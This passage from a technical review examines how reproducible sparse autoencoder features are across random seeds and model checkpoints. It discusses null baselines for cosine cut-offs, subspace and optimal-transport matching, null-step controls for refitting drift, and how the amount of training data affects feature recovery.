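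*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* proposes an evaluation procedure that addresses these concerns. It compares each agreement score with its own random-dictionary null, because one-to-one matching and best-partner matching have different chance levels. It also treats scores for pairs of seeds as dependent. Five seeds give ten pairs, but one badly trained dictionary affects four of them, so an error bar that treats the ten as independent will be too narrow. The procedure also checks whether matched features fire on the same tokens, have the same causal effects, and recover known features in synthetic data.

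With limited compute, reconstruction could look finished while the similarity of decoder directions was within 1.5% of chance. Longer training raised that similarity, but agreement in firing and function lagged behind. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the same findings, so the two count as one piece of evidence. A p-value is not enough here. In the example with 24,576 features, a mean similarity 1.5% above chance would be about 30 standard errors above it if the features were independent, even though the directions would barely agree.

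### What a cut-off of 0.7 means

Many studies use no null and count two features as the same if their cosine exceeds a fixed value, most often 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues use this value, as does *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026). As a guard against chance it is usually far stricter than it needs to be. The probability that the best of $m$ uniform random directions reaches a cosine of $t$ is at most

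$$m\,e^{-dt^2/2}$$

The chance that a given feature has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with at least one of 24,576 random features is below $10^{-77}$ in 768 dimensions and below one in a million in 100 dimensions. The cut-off fails only when the space has very few effective dimensions. With 20, 99% of features would have a random match above 0.7.

However, a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 is a loose test of whether two features are the same. It allows an angle of up to 45.6 degrees, so two perpendicular directions can both match a third. If a concept splits into two nearly unrelated features between checkpoints, both could count as the original. Larger dictionaries may produce more of these matches because they divide concepts more finely, so an increase in matches with a larger dictionary need not mean that the model has become more stable.

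The number of matches also depends on the cut-off. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it, the share of reproducible features fell for every SAE design they tried, but the ranking of the designs stayed the same. Comparisons between designs are therefore safer than statements such as "half of the features persisted". For the related task of finding duplicate features within one dictionary, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) criticises single cut-offs and uses four values from 0.6 to 0.9. Testing several cut-offs would show whether a claim about checkpoints depends on the value chosen, but not how similar two features would look by chance.

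Average scores also need to be compared with chance. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, treats a mean matched cosine of about 0.35 as low consistency and concludes that different seeds find different but equally valid decompositions. With 512 random features to choose from, a feature's best match has a median cosine of 0.37 in 64 dimensions and 0.11 in 768. A mean of 0.35 could therefore be chance in a small network or substantial agreement in a larger one. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes its mean best cosine as a score on which 1 is perfect agreement. For its 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, the chance level under the uniform null is about 0.09.

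Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) report values of about 0.80 for a score based on one-to-one matching and propose that researchers routinely publish such scores. The null for that score needs to use one-to-one matching too. The chance level under one-to-one matching cannot be higher than under best-partner matching, because no feature can be paired with a closer partner than its best one.

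## Agreement between independently trained dictionaries

If a feature has no match above chance in a later checkpoint's dictionary, either the model lost the feature or the dictionary failed to learn it. Training several dictionaries on the same checkpoint with different seeds shows how often a dictionary misses a feature the model has, because the model is identical in each run. If other seeds rarely recover a feature at its own checkpoint, we can't use later dictionaries to tell what happened to it.

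### How often a single feature recurs

Gerasimov and colleagues train $N+1$ dictionaries on the same activation vectors and choose one as the anchor. For each anchor feature $i$, they count how many of the other $N$ dictionaries contain a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7:

$$\hat p_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j\cos\big(d_i^{(0)},d_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}$$

They call a feature stable if this recurrence rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. Their main experiment used 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2. The mean rate was about 0.75, but few features were near it. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. All runs saw the same tokens in the same order, so the rates reflect only differences in the random starting weights. Varying the data order between runs as well would probably lower them.

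Few researchers can train 96 dictionaries per checkpoint. If a feature recurs in all $N$ other dictionaries, the 95% lower confidence limit on its true recurrence rate is $0.05^{1/N}$. This limit is 0.47 for four comparisons, 0.72 for nine and 0.85 for 19, and reaching 0.95 takes 59. Five dictionaries, which give four comparisons per feature, are therefore enough to discard the worst features but too few to confirm that a feature recurs reliably.

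### What share of features recurs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter rule. They matched features one-to-one twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two dictionaries shared 42% of their features on the 160-million-parameter Pythia and 30% on Meta's larger open model, Llama 3 8B. The Llama dictionaries were also four times as wide, so the difference cannot be attributed to the model alone.

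Among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell with each added seed, and a power law with a constant floor fitted the decline better than one without. That suggests some features would stay unmatched however many dictionaries one trained, though nine seeds are few for that extrapolation.

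Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs on whole-text embeddings from Google's gemini-embedding-2 model. For three widths, they trained a second SAE with a different seed. They matched features one-to-one by decoder direction alone.

| Study | Activations | Features | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, feed-forward layer | 32,768 | 42% |
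| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feed-forward layer | 131,072 | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 | 75% (mean recurrence) |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 512 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 32,768 | 54.5% |

The fall from 91.8% to 54.5% may not be due to width alone, although Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap in wider dictionaries. The widest dictionary had 64 active features per text instead of 32, and Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, found that more active features lower agreement. All three widths also had the same number of training steps, so each feature in the widest dictionary was active about a quarter as often during training as one in the 4,096-feature dictionary. Some of the drop may therefore come from too little training.

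Width does not always have this effect. When Gerasimov and colleagues widened the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Researchers therefore need to measure this share separately for each checkpoint, using the same layer and recipe as in the checkpoint comparison, rather than rely on a figure from a similar model.

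### Dictionaries that agree more

Stability also depends on the type of dictionary. At layer 7 of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found 81% stable features in a ReLU dictionary with a sparsity penalty and 52% in a TopK dictionary with about as many active features. The ReLU dictionary explained less of the variance, 83% against 89%. JumpReLU, which gives each feature a learned threshold, had 62% stable features and explained 88% of the variance, so it was more stable than TopK with nearly the same fit. With more training, the unstable share in the TopK dictionary fell but levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

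*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tests a different remedy, an added penalty on the squared size of the dictionary's weights. On a 70-million-parameter Pythia model with three seeds, the share of live features that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But with 40 active features per token, the penalty also reduced the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a useful gain but proportionally much smaller than the rise in their share.

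The paper's discussion suggests that much of the benefit comes from settling on a suitable dictionary size, but leaves the comparison with a small unpenalised dictionary to future work. Peng and colleagues found high agreement at small widths, which is consistent with this. Pruning also carries a risk when comparing checkpoints, because a feature that the penalty almost removes could remain in one checkpoint's dictionary and be missing from the next, even if the model has hardly changed.

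Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest recurrence, and briefly trained the combined dictionary. This dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. Some of the selected features became less reproducible during the training, so anyone who uses the method should estimate recurrence again afterwards.

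### Noise, or different bases for the same subspace

Dictionaries may disagree because unstable features are noise, directions that a dictionary happened to learn and that have little to do with the model. A masking experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues gives this some support. They removed either a set of stable features or four times as many unstable ones from the reconstructed activation vectors, then ran GPT-2 on the result. Removing the stable features hurt both the reconstruction and the next-word predictions far more. Stable features fire about 2.4 times as often, so removing four times as many unstable ones more than makes up for the difference in frequency. It does not make up for the difference in strength, because more of the stable features fire very strongly. Averaging over all tokens can also hide the importance of a feature that fires on only a few of them.

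Automatic descriptions of stable and unstable features also differ. They mentioned a "substring" for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, and a "phrase" for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones. Unstable features are thus more often about spelling, a reproducible pattern that pure noise would not obviously produce.

The other reading is that several sets of directions describe the same part of the activation space about equally well, and the seed decides which set a dictionary learns. Suppose one dictionary has the three perpendicular directions $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, and another has

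$$\tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad \tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2)$$

Suppose two dictionaries each contain three perpendicular feature directions that span the same three-dimensional space, but one set is rotated relative to the other. If no cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, a cut-off of 0.7 finds no matches, even though the sets span the same space. A real sparse autoencoder (SAE) must also use few active features and no negative strengths, so not every rotated set would fit the data equally well. Ambiguity about which directions to use is most plausible where a concept varies continuously, or where many features share a few dimensions.

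Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic case of the second kind, with 80 features in general position in 32 dimensions and 20 more confined to a plane. The 80 features recurred almost perfectly across seeds, while those learned for the plane recurred about a quarter of the time, although their subspace was still more similar between seeds than expected by chance. Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the low recurrence, because four evenly spaced directions are enough to give every direction in a plane a partner with a cosine above 0.7. The learned features must have been few, bunched together, or partly outside the plane.

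Peng and colleagues propose that a dictionary recovers the most common features of the data first and has too few slots for all the rest. Two seeds would then agree on common features but include different rare ones, even without noise or rotation. How common a feature was did predict whether it also appeared in every larger dictionary, with an AUC (the chance of ranking a persistent feature above a non-persistent one) of 0.80 to 0.92 at the larger widths. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the most frequent features tended to recur across seeds, though many unmatched features also fired often. They also found unmatched features with accurate descriptions, as one would expect if each dictionary leaves out some real features.

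### Comparing subspaces

When single features do not recur, the space they span still may. Gerasimov and colleagues measure this as follows. Put the decoder directions of a group of features in dictionary $s$ into the columns of a matrix $X_s$, and do the same for dictionary $a$. Find the $r$ main directions of $X_a$ by singular value decomposition, and let $P_a$ be the projection onto them. The share of $s$'s group that lies in $a$'s subspace is

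$$\mathrm{EV}(a\to s)=\frac{\lVert P_aX_s\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_s\rVert_F^2}$$

where the norm sums the squares of all entries. The ceiling is $\mathrm{EV}(s\to s)$, which uses $s$'s own main directions. A random subspace gives $r/d$ on average in $d$ dimensions. For the three directions above, $\mathrm{EV}$ is 1, while a random three-dimensional subspace of 768 dimensions would give 0.004.

For the unstable features of GPT-2, the value across seeds was close to the ceiling. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one dictionary also worked nearly as well on another. Both results suggest that unstable features lie in a region shared across dictionaries, rather than being pure noise. But that region is large, with an effective rank of at least 450. A random 450-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional space would capture 59% of any set of directions,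 so a researcher can learn little from this agreement about what happened to one concept.

Small groups of features are more informative. A researcher could take the features in each dictionary that fire mainly on the names of months and compare the three or four main directions of each group. Suppose the similarity is 0.90 between two dictionaries at checkpoint A and 0.89 between a dictionary at A and one at checkpoint B. In that case, if individual month features don't match, this is no evidence that the model changed. If the second value were 0.50, the subspace spanned by those directions would seem to have moved. Like decoder cosines, this comparison needs the checkpoints to share a coordinate system.

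### When two features count as the same

A match rate also depends on what counts as a match. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish three similarities between a feature $j$ of one dictionary and a feature $k$ of another. The first is the decoder cosine. The other two are

$$\rho_{jk}=\frac{\mathbb E[f_jf_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[f_j^2]\,\mathbb E[f_k^2]}},\qquad
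s_{jk}=\frac{\mathbb E[e_j\cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E\lVert e_j\rVert^2\,\mathbb E\lVert e_k\rVert^2}}$$

Activation similarity $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between the strengths of features $j$ and $k$, computed without subtracting the means. Causal similarity $s_{jk}$ compares the effects of removing each feature. Removing feature $j$ changes the model's output by $e_j(x)=F(x-f_j(x)d_j)-F(x)$, where $F$ is everything the model does after the layer in question.

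Direction similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely. Two features may have the same direction but never fire on the same token, or always fire together but have perpendicular directions. Causal similarity depends on both directions and activations. If $F$ were linear with matrix $J$, causal similarity would be the activation similarity times the cosine between $Jd_j$ and $Jd_k$. Two features with an activation similarity of 0.6 could then have a causal similarity of at most 0.6, even if their directions were identical. Perpendicular directions could still have identical effects if the later layers turned both into the same change in the output. Real models are not linear, so these results hold only approximately, for small removals.

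All three measures compare features in pairs, but a feature that has split has no single counterpart. If a feature's activity divides evenly between two features that fire on different tokens, its activation similarity to each is $\sqrt{1/2}=0.71$. If it divides evenly among three such features, the similarity to each is 0.58, and a cut-off of 0.7 would make the original feature appear to have vanished.

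To allow for this, Suvorikova and colleagues spread each feature over several partners. They measure each feature's energy (its mean squared strength) as a share of its dictionary's total, and use optimal transport to move these shares from one dictionary to the other. Moving energy between two features carries a penalty of $2(1-\rho_{jk})$ per unit, and the plan minimises the total penalty plus a small smoothing term. In one pair of dictionaries for a tiny story-writing model, a feature in each responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sent 98.75% of the first feature's energy to the second, but this made up only 55% of what the second received. The first feature therefore had a clear counterpart, but that counterpart covered more than the first did, which a yes-or-no match would not show.

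The plan must send all the energy somewhere, so even a feature with no counterpart gets partners. A researcher should therefore report what fraction of the energy went to partners below a stated cost. Energy is also measured in shares, so if a new feature takes 20% at the later checkpoint, the plan has to fill that 20% from older features, even if none of them changed. The fractions also depend on the text and the amount of smoothing, and Suvorikova and colleagues caution that they do not establish that features have the same meaning or effect.

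### Correcting the match rate between checkpoints

Suppose that 50% of the features at checkpoint A have a match in a dictionary from checkpoint B. Whether that is a sign of change depends on how many have a match in a second dictionary from A. Let $p_i$ be the recurrence rate of feature $i$ at A, and let $s_i$ be 1 if the feature persisted to B and 0 if not. If a persisting feature is as easy to recover at B as at A, and a lost feature never finds a match, then the expected match rates within A and between A and B are

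$$w=\frac1m\sum_i p_i,\qquad b=\frac1m\sum_i p_is_i,\qquad \frac bw=\frac{\sum_i p_is_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

for a dictionary of $m$ features. With the 54.5% that Peng and colleagues found at width 32,768 as the rate within a checkpoint, the ratio is $0.50/0.545=0.92$. About 92% of trackable features persisted, where each feature counts in proportion to its recurrence rate. Without the correction, it would look as if half of them had gone.

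The ratio can stay high even when many features disappear, if those features were not trackable. For example, if half of the features recur every time and the other half recur 9% of the time, the average is the same 54.5%. If the model then kept all of the first half and lost all of the second, $b$ would be 50% and the ratio still 92%, although half of the features had vanished. It is safer to compute the ratio for stable features only, and to report how many features that leaves out.

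Dictionaries trained on one checkpoint may also agree with each other more than dictionaries trained on the other do. This is likely early in training, since Gerasimov and colleagues found almost no stable features in a random model. If dictionaries of equal size learn features independently of one another, the expected rate between checkpoints is at most $\sqrt{w_Aw_B}$, the geometric mean of the two rates within checkpoints, which should replace $w$. With rates of 54.5% at A and 62% at B, the geometric mean is 58.1%, and the estimate falls from 92% to 86%. The ratio will be below 1 if some features are easy to learn at one checkpoint and hard at the other, even when no features have vanished.

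False matches push the estimate up. If a lost feature still finds a partner above the cut-off with probability $f$, because a related feature lies close by, the corrected estimate is

$$\frac{b-f}{w-f}$$

which is 91% for $f=0.05$. The share of features with a second partner above the cut-off gives a rough idea of $f$. It is probably small at a cosine of 0.7. When Peng and colleagues discarded every match with a competitor, agreement between dictionaries trained on different text fell only from 26–59% to 25–57%.

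Sharing a seed between dictionaries can also distort the comparison. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. If the dictionaries for A and B share a seed but the two dictionaries for A do not, the shared seed raises only the rate between checkpoints. This could hide real changes and even push the ratio above 1.

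With tens of thousands of features, the sampling error of a single match rate is tiny, but the variation between seeds may not be. If the rate within A ranged from 52.5% to 56.5% depending on the pair of seeds, the estimate of 92% would range from 95% to 88%. Peng and colleagues compared one pair per width, so their table doesn't show this spread. A researcher with several dictionaries at each checkpoint can leave out one at a time and see how much the ratio changes.

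### Repeating the change, not only the feature

A feature may recur in every dictionary while its apparent change shows up in only one pair, so the change needs to be replicated separately. Suvorikova and colleagues illustrate this with a comparison of topics rather than checkpoints. Five dictionaries for the tiny story-writing model disagreed slightly more on stories about family than on stories about animals, by 0.026 on their cost scale. The 95% interval for this difference was 0.023 to 0.030 when it included only the uncertainty from the sample of stories, but almost three times as wide, 0.016 to 0.037, when it was based on variation between seeds instead. The difference persisted with 20 seeds, but in three other models, with ten seeds each, the intervals included zero.

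One way to test whether a feature changed between checkpoints A and B is to train a dictionary for each checkpoint with several new pairs of seeds, find the feature's counterpart in every dictionary, and measure the change separately in each pair. Each pair counts as one observation, so if the feature grows stronger in all of five independent pairs, a two-sided sign test gives $p=2/2^5=0.06$, and six out of six gives 0.03. A rotation recurs if the feature's directions in the A dictionaries cluster around one direction and those in the B dictionaries cluster around another. If the feature has a different angle in every B dictionary, the rotation is more likely to be seed noise.

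A feature can be said to have disappeared only if it was found consistently by dictionaries trained on the earlier checkpoint. A feature that appears in half of the dictionaries will be missing from all five at B about 3% of the time, even if the model still has it. For a feature that appears in 95% of dictionaries, the probability is about three in ten million. Both figures assume that features the model keeps are as easy to find at B as they were at the earlier checkpoint.

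Claims about a whole dictionary can be more consistent across seeds than claims about its individual features. Peng and colleagues trained two dictionaries of width 32,768 with different seeds, and only 54.5% of the two dictionaries' features matched each other. But the share of features with a match in both of the larger dictionaries they trained was almost the same, at 48.5% for one seed and 48.8% for the other. The finding that about half of the features persist therefore replicated, although a list of the persistent features would have been rather different for each seed.

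Training several dictionaries with different seeds on one model does not show how much the results would vary if the model itself were retrained. *PhysSAE* trains three networks for each physics equation and three dictionaries for each network. Comparing the nine dictionaries for an equation can separate variation between networks from variation between dictionaries trained on the same network, but they provide evidence from only three network training runs.

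### Biases that every seed shares

Dictionaries trained from different seeds can agree partly because they share settings that the researcher chose, such as the number of active features. At width 4,096, two of Peng and colleagues' dictionaries with 32 active features agreed on 87.0% of their features. When one of the pair had 128 active features instead, agreement fell to 72.0%. At width 512, the same change lowered agreement from 91.8% to 76.0%.

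Peng and colleagues' features for the first letters of words show how such a setting could mislead a study of checkpoints. Their dictionaries with 512 and 131,072 features each had one for words starting with "a". The dictionary with 2,048 had no feature that covered all these words. It had separate ones for words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as", each of which mixed in part of the general "a" direction. The general feature returned at medium widths when they allowed more active features. They did not check whether other seeds at width 2,048 give the same mixtures, but the high agreement at neighbouring widths makes this likely for many features. The general feature could then be missing for every seed, even though the embedding model was the same throughout. Likewise, if training the model shifted the balance between general and specific features, the general one could vanish at the same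 checkpoint for every seed.

Training with more seeds will not reveal this kind of bias. Changing the dictionary's width, number of active features or type might, as long as the researcher makes the same change at both checkpoints. Even a feature that appears in all of these dictionaries may have no causal role in the model, because the dictionaries learn to reconstruct activation vectors whether or not later layers use the information in those vectors.

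## Refitting the dictionary while the model stays fixed

Training dictionaries from fresh seeds shows how reliably a feature reappears when training starts over, but a warm-started chain initialises each dictionary from the previous one. Its features usually move far less than they would with a change of seed, so a real change could easily be smaller than the disagreement between fresh seeds and go unnoticed. A better control is to repeat the chain's brief refit on the checkpoint that the dictionary already fits.

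### The null step

Let $D_A$ be a dictionary trained on checkpoint A. In a real step, the researcher copies $D_A$ and continues training the copy on activation vectors from checkpoint B. In a null step, the copy continues training on activation vectors from A. The model is frozen, so any movement of the features comes from retraining. The full control has four parts:

1. Run the same text through A and B and keep the activation vectors of both.
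2. Train several copies of $D_A$ on the vectors from A, changing only the seed that sets the order of the data.
3. Train several more copies on the vectors from B, with the same recipe and new seeds.
4. For every feature, record the cosine between its direction in $D_A$ and its direction in each copy.

The null hypothesis is that vectors from B move the features no further than vectors from A do.

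The recipe covers the token budget, batch size, learning-rate schedule, sparsity setting, any resetting of dead features, and whether the optimiser keeps its running averages or starts afresh. Xu and colleagues tripled the token budget from the sixth dictionary in their chain onwards, so a control for that chain would need null steps of both lengths. With only one length, extra movement in the later dictionaries could reflect the larger budget.

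Stopping rules can also distort the comparison. If training ends when the loss stops improving, a null step may end almost at once, because $D_A$ already fits A, while the real step runs much longer and has more time to move the features. The researcher should therefore also run null steps for as many updates as the real step took. If the two kinds of null step give different results, the length of training explains part of the apparent change.

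A trained dictionary can change when it is refitted to an unchanged model, for two reasons. Each batch is a small sample, so the weights keep jittering, especially if the learning rate rises again at the start of the refit. The dictionary may also not have finished training. Liu found that reconstruction levels off long before the directions settle, so a refit can keep moving every feature the way it was already going. Jitter differs from seed to seed, whereas unfinished training moves a feature in much the same direction each time.

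### How much of the movement comes from refitting

For two directions of length 1 with cosine $c$, the squared distance between them is

$$\lVert d'-d\rVert^2=2(1-c)$$

Suppose the real step has a mean cosine of 0.90 and the null step 0.92. The mean squared displacements are then 0.20 and 0.16. If the displacement in the real step is the sum of a refit part $u$ and a model part $v$, then

$$\mathbb E\lVert u+v\rVert^2=\mathbb E\lVert u\rVert^2+\mathbb E\lVert v\rVert^2+2\,\mathbb E[u\cdot v]$$

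The last term vanishes if the two parts are independent and at least one of them averages to zero. Refitting then accounts for $0.16/0.20$, or 80%, of the squared displacement. In terms of the mean cosines, the share is

$$s=\frac{1-c_{\text{null}}}{1-c_{\text{real}}}$$

The remaining 0.04 corresponds to a cosine of 0.98, or a turn of about 11 degrees. Subtracting the null step's turn of about 23 degrees from the real step's turn of about 26 would give only 3 degrees. The angles can't be subtracted this way because independent turns in a space of hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so their squares add. Even when refitting accounts for 80% of the measured change, the model's own change can therefore be quite easy to see once the noise is removed.

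The independence assumption can fail in either direction. If the refit on A and the change in the model push a feature in opposite directions, they partly cancel in the real step. The null step can then move the feature further than the real step did, which puts the share above 100%.

### Null chains

Refit noise can build up along a chain. A null chain measures this by running several null steps in a row, each starting from the dictionary that the last one produced, with the model frozen throughout. If each step turns a feature in a fresh random direction, only the part along the old direction survives on average, so the mean cosines multiply:

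$$c_n=c_1^{\,n},\qquad 0.92^7\approx0.56$$

After seven null steps, the average feature would be 56 degrees from where it began, even though the model had not changed. Most features would fail the usual cut-off of 0.7.

That calculation assumes a random walk. If the features vary randomly around fixed directions, the similarity between two refits doesn't depend on how many steps separate them, and the cosine after seven steps is still about 0.92. A dictionary that hasn't finished training may change quickly at first and then slow down. One null step isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a study that reports drift along a chain needs a null chain of the same length.

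The share of the change attributed to refitting also depends on the length of the chain. If each real step has a cosine of 0.90 and each null step has a cosine of 0.92, the share is 80% for one step. After seven such steps, the cosines are 0.48 and 0.56, and the share rises to 85%. For a random walk, the logarithm of the null cosine divided by the logarithm of the real cosine is 79% at any length.

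Spacing the checkpoints more widely can reduce the share of movement that comes from refitting. In the same example, the cosines for the model's own changes would multiply to about 0.86 over seven steps. If the researcher used a single refit from the first checkpoint to the last, and that refit still had a null cosine of 0.92, refitting would account for a little under 40% of the movement. A high share over closely spaced checkpoints may mean only that the model had little time to change between refits. With wide spacing, however, a brief refit may not be able to follow a large change.

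### A study of 112 checkpoint dictionaries

*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data and code released with an anonymous 2026 manuscript under double-blind review, applies this control to fine-tuning. The language model's activation vectors have 896 entries, and each dictionary has 7,168 features. The study covers five fine-tuning chains. One used supervised fine-tuning and had eight checkpoints. The other four used PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and had eight, six, three and three checkpoints. One of these four used shuffled rewards. The study trained a warm-started dictionary for each checkpoint at each of four layers, for a total of 112.

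As a control, the study ran a main null step at each layer and repeated it with about a dozen seeds. The documentation gives 12 seeds per layer in one place and 44 across four layers in another, which would be 11 each. The study also ran three seven-step null chains at each layer. A separate repeat at layer 18 has four real chains and four null chains, all seven steps long.

The documentation gives shares only for a JumpReLU dictionary at layer 18, where refitting accounted for 95.1% of the apparent drift, or 91.3% after a correction for dead features. It gives no formula for the share, but according to the documentation, both figures can be recomputed from the recorded tables, which include the mean decoder cosine and the fraction of dead features at each step. That fits the ratio $s$ above, but a ratio of angles or distances would fit too. If the 95.1% figure is $s$ and the real step had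 a cosine of 0.90, the null step's cosine would have been 0.905.

The correction matters because dead features usually stay still, so each adds a cosine of 1 to the average. With $\delta$ for the fraction of dead features, the mean squared displacement of the live ones is $2(1-c)/(1-\delta)$, so the corrected share is

$$s'=s\,\frac{1-\delta_{\text{real}}}{1-\delta_{\text{null}}}$$

If 20% of features were dead in the real step and 10% in the null step, a share of 80% would fall to 71%. On this reading, the study's fall from 95.1% to 91.3% means the real step had about 4% fewer live features than the null step. The formula assumes that dead features don't move, but a feature that died halfway through the refit had already moved, and some training recipes reset dead features or shrink all weights slightly at each update. Comparing only features that are live in every copy would avoid the problem.

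These shares are useful as a warning but weak as estimates. The manuscript has not passed review, the two stated figures come from one layer and one type of dictionary, and their exact meaning has to be inferred. The repeats with new seeds cover only the dictionary, not the fine-tuning run. The documentation openly reports other weaknesses. No dictionary reconstructed layer 23 acceptably, so the manuscript does not interpret that layer. It also excludes an earlier set of dictionaries whose activation threshold received no gradient.

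### Whether the displacements agree in direction

A share compares only the sizes of the movements. The study also tests their directions, using the real and null chains at layer 18. If retraining alone moves a feature, its displacement on B should be no different from its displacement on A. If changes in the model moved it, the displacements on B should have something in common that those on A lack. The documentation lists the data for this test but not its outcome.

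Write $m$ for the displacement of one feature that the model causes, $n$ for the part of the refit that is the same for every seed, and $\varepsilon$ for the part that differs between seeds. The displacement is $m+n+\varepsilon$ in a real step and $n+\varepsilon$ in a null step. Averaging the inner products over pairs of runs with different seeds removes $\varepsilon$ and gives

$$R=\lVert m+n\rVert^2,\qquad N=\lVert n\rVert^2,\qquad X=(m+n)\cdot n$$

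for two real steps, two null steps, and one of each. The part due to the model is then

$$\lVert m\rVert^2=R+N-2X$$

Unlike the share, this estimate does not need $m$ and $n$ to be perpendicular. In the earlier example, the squared displacements were 0.20 and 0.16. If $R$ is 0.07 and $N$ and $X$ are both 0.03, the model's part is $0.07+0.03-0.06=0.04$, the same as before. The cosine is $0.07/0.20=0.35$ between two real displacements and $0.03/0.16$, or about 0.19, between two null displacements.

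Although the model is frozen, the null cosine in this example is well above chance for random directions in 896 dimensions, where the standard deviation is 0.03. A researcher who ran only the real steps would find displacements that agree far better than chance and might take this as proof that the model had changed. Some of that agreement comes from unfinished training of the dictionary, and the researcher needs the null steps to measure how much.

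Averaging the displacements over several seeds also makes a small change easier to detect. With four seeds, the squared size of the part that differs between seeds falls to a quarter, while $m$ and $n$ stay the same. Subtracting the average null displacement from the average real one then gives a direction for the change, which the researcher can look for in further runs. The directions are comparable only if every run starts from the same $D_A$. After the first step of a chain, each run starts from a different dictionary, and the displacements may disagree for that reason alone.

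### New training tokens and new evaluation tokens

A null step can reuse the text that $D_A$ trained on or draw new text. If it reuses the text, the dictionary moves because of batch order and further training. New text adds movement because the dictionary had also fitted the particular sample it was trained on. If the real step uses new text, the null step must too, and the safest choice is to run identical text through A and B.

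Resampling the evaluation tokens is a separate check that keeps the dictionaries fixed and changes the text used to measure them. Decoder cosines stay the same because they depend only on the weights, but firing rates, correlations of feature strengths and the effects of ablation can change. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 fires about 100 times in a million tokens, which suggests a sampling error of about 10%. If it fires in bursts of ten within a document, there are only about ten independent bursts, and the error is closer to 32%. The researcher should therefore resample whole documents rather than single tokens, and use the same documents for both checkpoints in each resample.

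One seed often controls several of these sources of variation at once. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed set the dictionary's starting weights and the samples used for training and evaluation. Results were similar for the two seeds tried, which suggests that the three sources together had little effect. If the results had differed, the comparison could not have shown which source was responsible. To separate the effect of the dictionary from that of the evaluation text, a researcher can train several dictionaries on different samples and measure each of them on the same set of evaluation samples. Comparing dictionaries on one evaluation sample shows how much the results depend on the dictionary, and comparing one dictionary's results across samples shows how much they depend on the evaluation text.

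Crosscoders are also sensitive to which data each side receives. *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal* found no exclusive features when both sides received identical activations from one model, but a great many when the two sides received different halves of the data.

### How much the training sample matters

The amount of training text strongly affects which features a dictionary learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on random samples of 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. It uses Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule, again with a cut-off of 0.7. BatchTopK, one of the designs in the table, keeps the largest feature strengths across a whole batch of tokens instead of a fixed number for each token.

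| Model | Dictionary type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

Reconstruction quality hardly changed over the same range. One BatchTopK dictionary on Pythia-160M preserved 94.6% of the model's predictive performance with 5 million vectors and 96.1% with 500 million.

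Despite the low figures, the small dictionaries seem to have partly matched the reference. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B with 5 million vectors, the matched decoder directions had a mean cosine of 0.454, and 67% of features had the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings. On Qwen3-8B with 50 million, the share of matched features rises from 18% to 49% when the cut-off is lowered to 0.5, and to 73% at 0.3. Many features seem to be partly formed, with directions that have not yet settled.

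The cause is less certain because Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed across budgets, but also that they used each selected vector only once. With their batch size of 2,048, a single pass takes about 2,400 steps for 5 million vectors and about 244,000 for 500 million, so the two statements conflict unless something else varied. If the smaller runs were also shorter, the table combines the effects of less data and less training.

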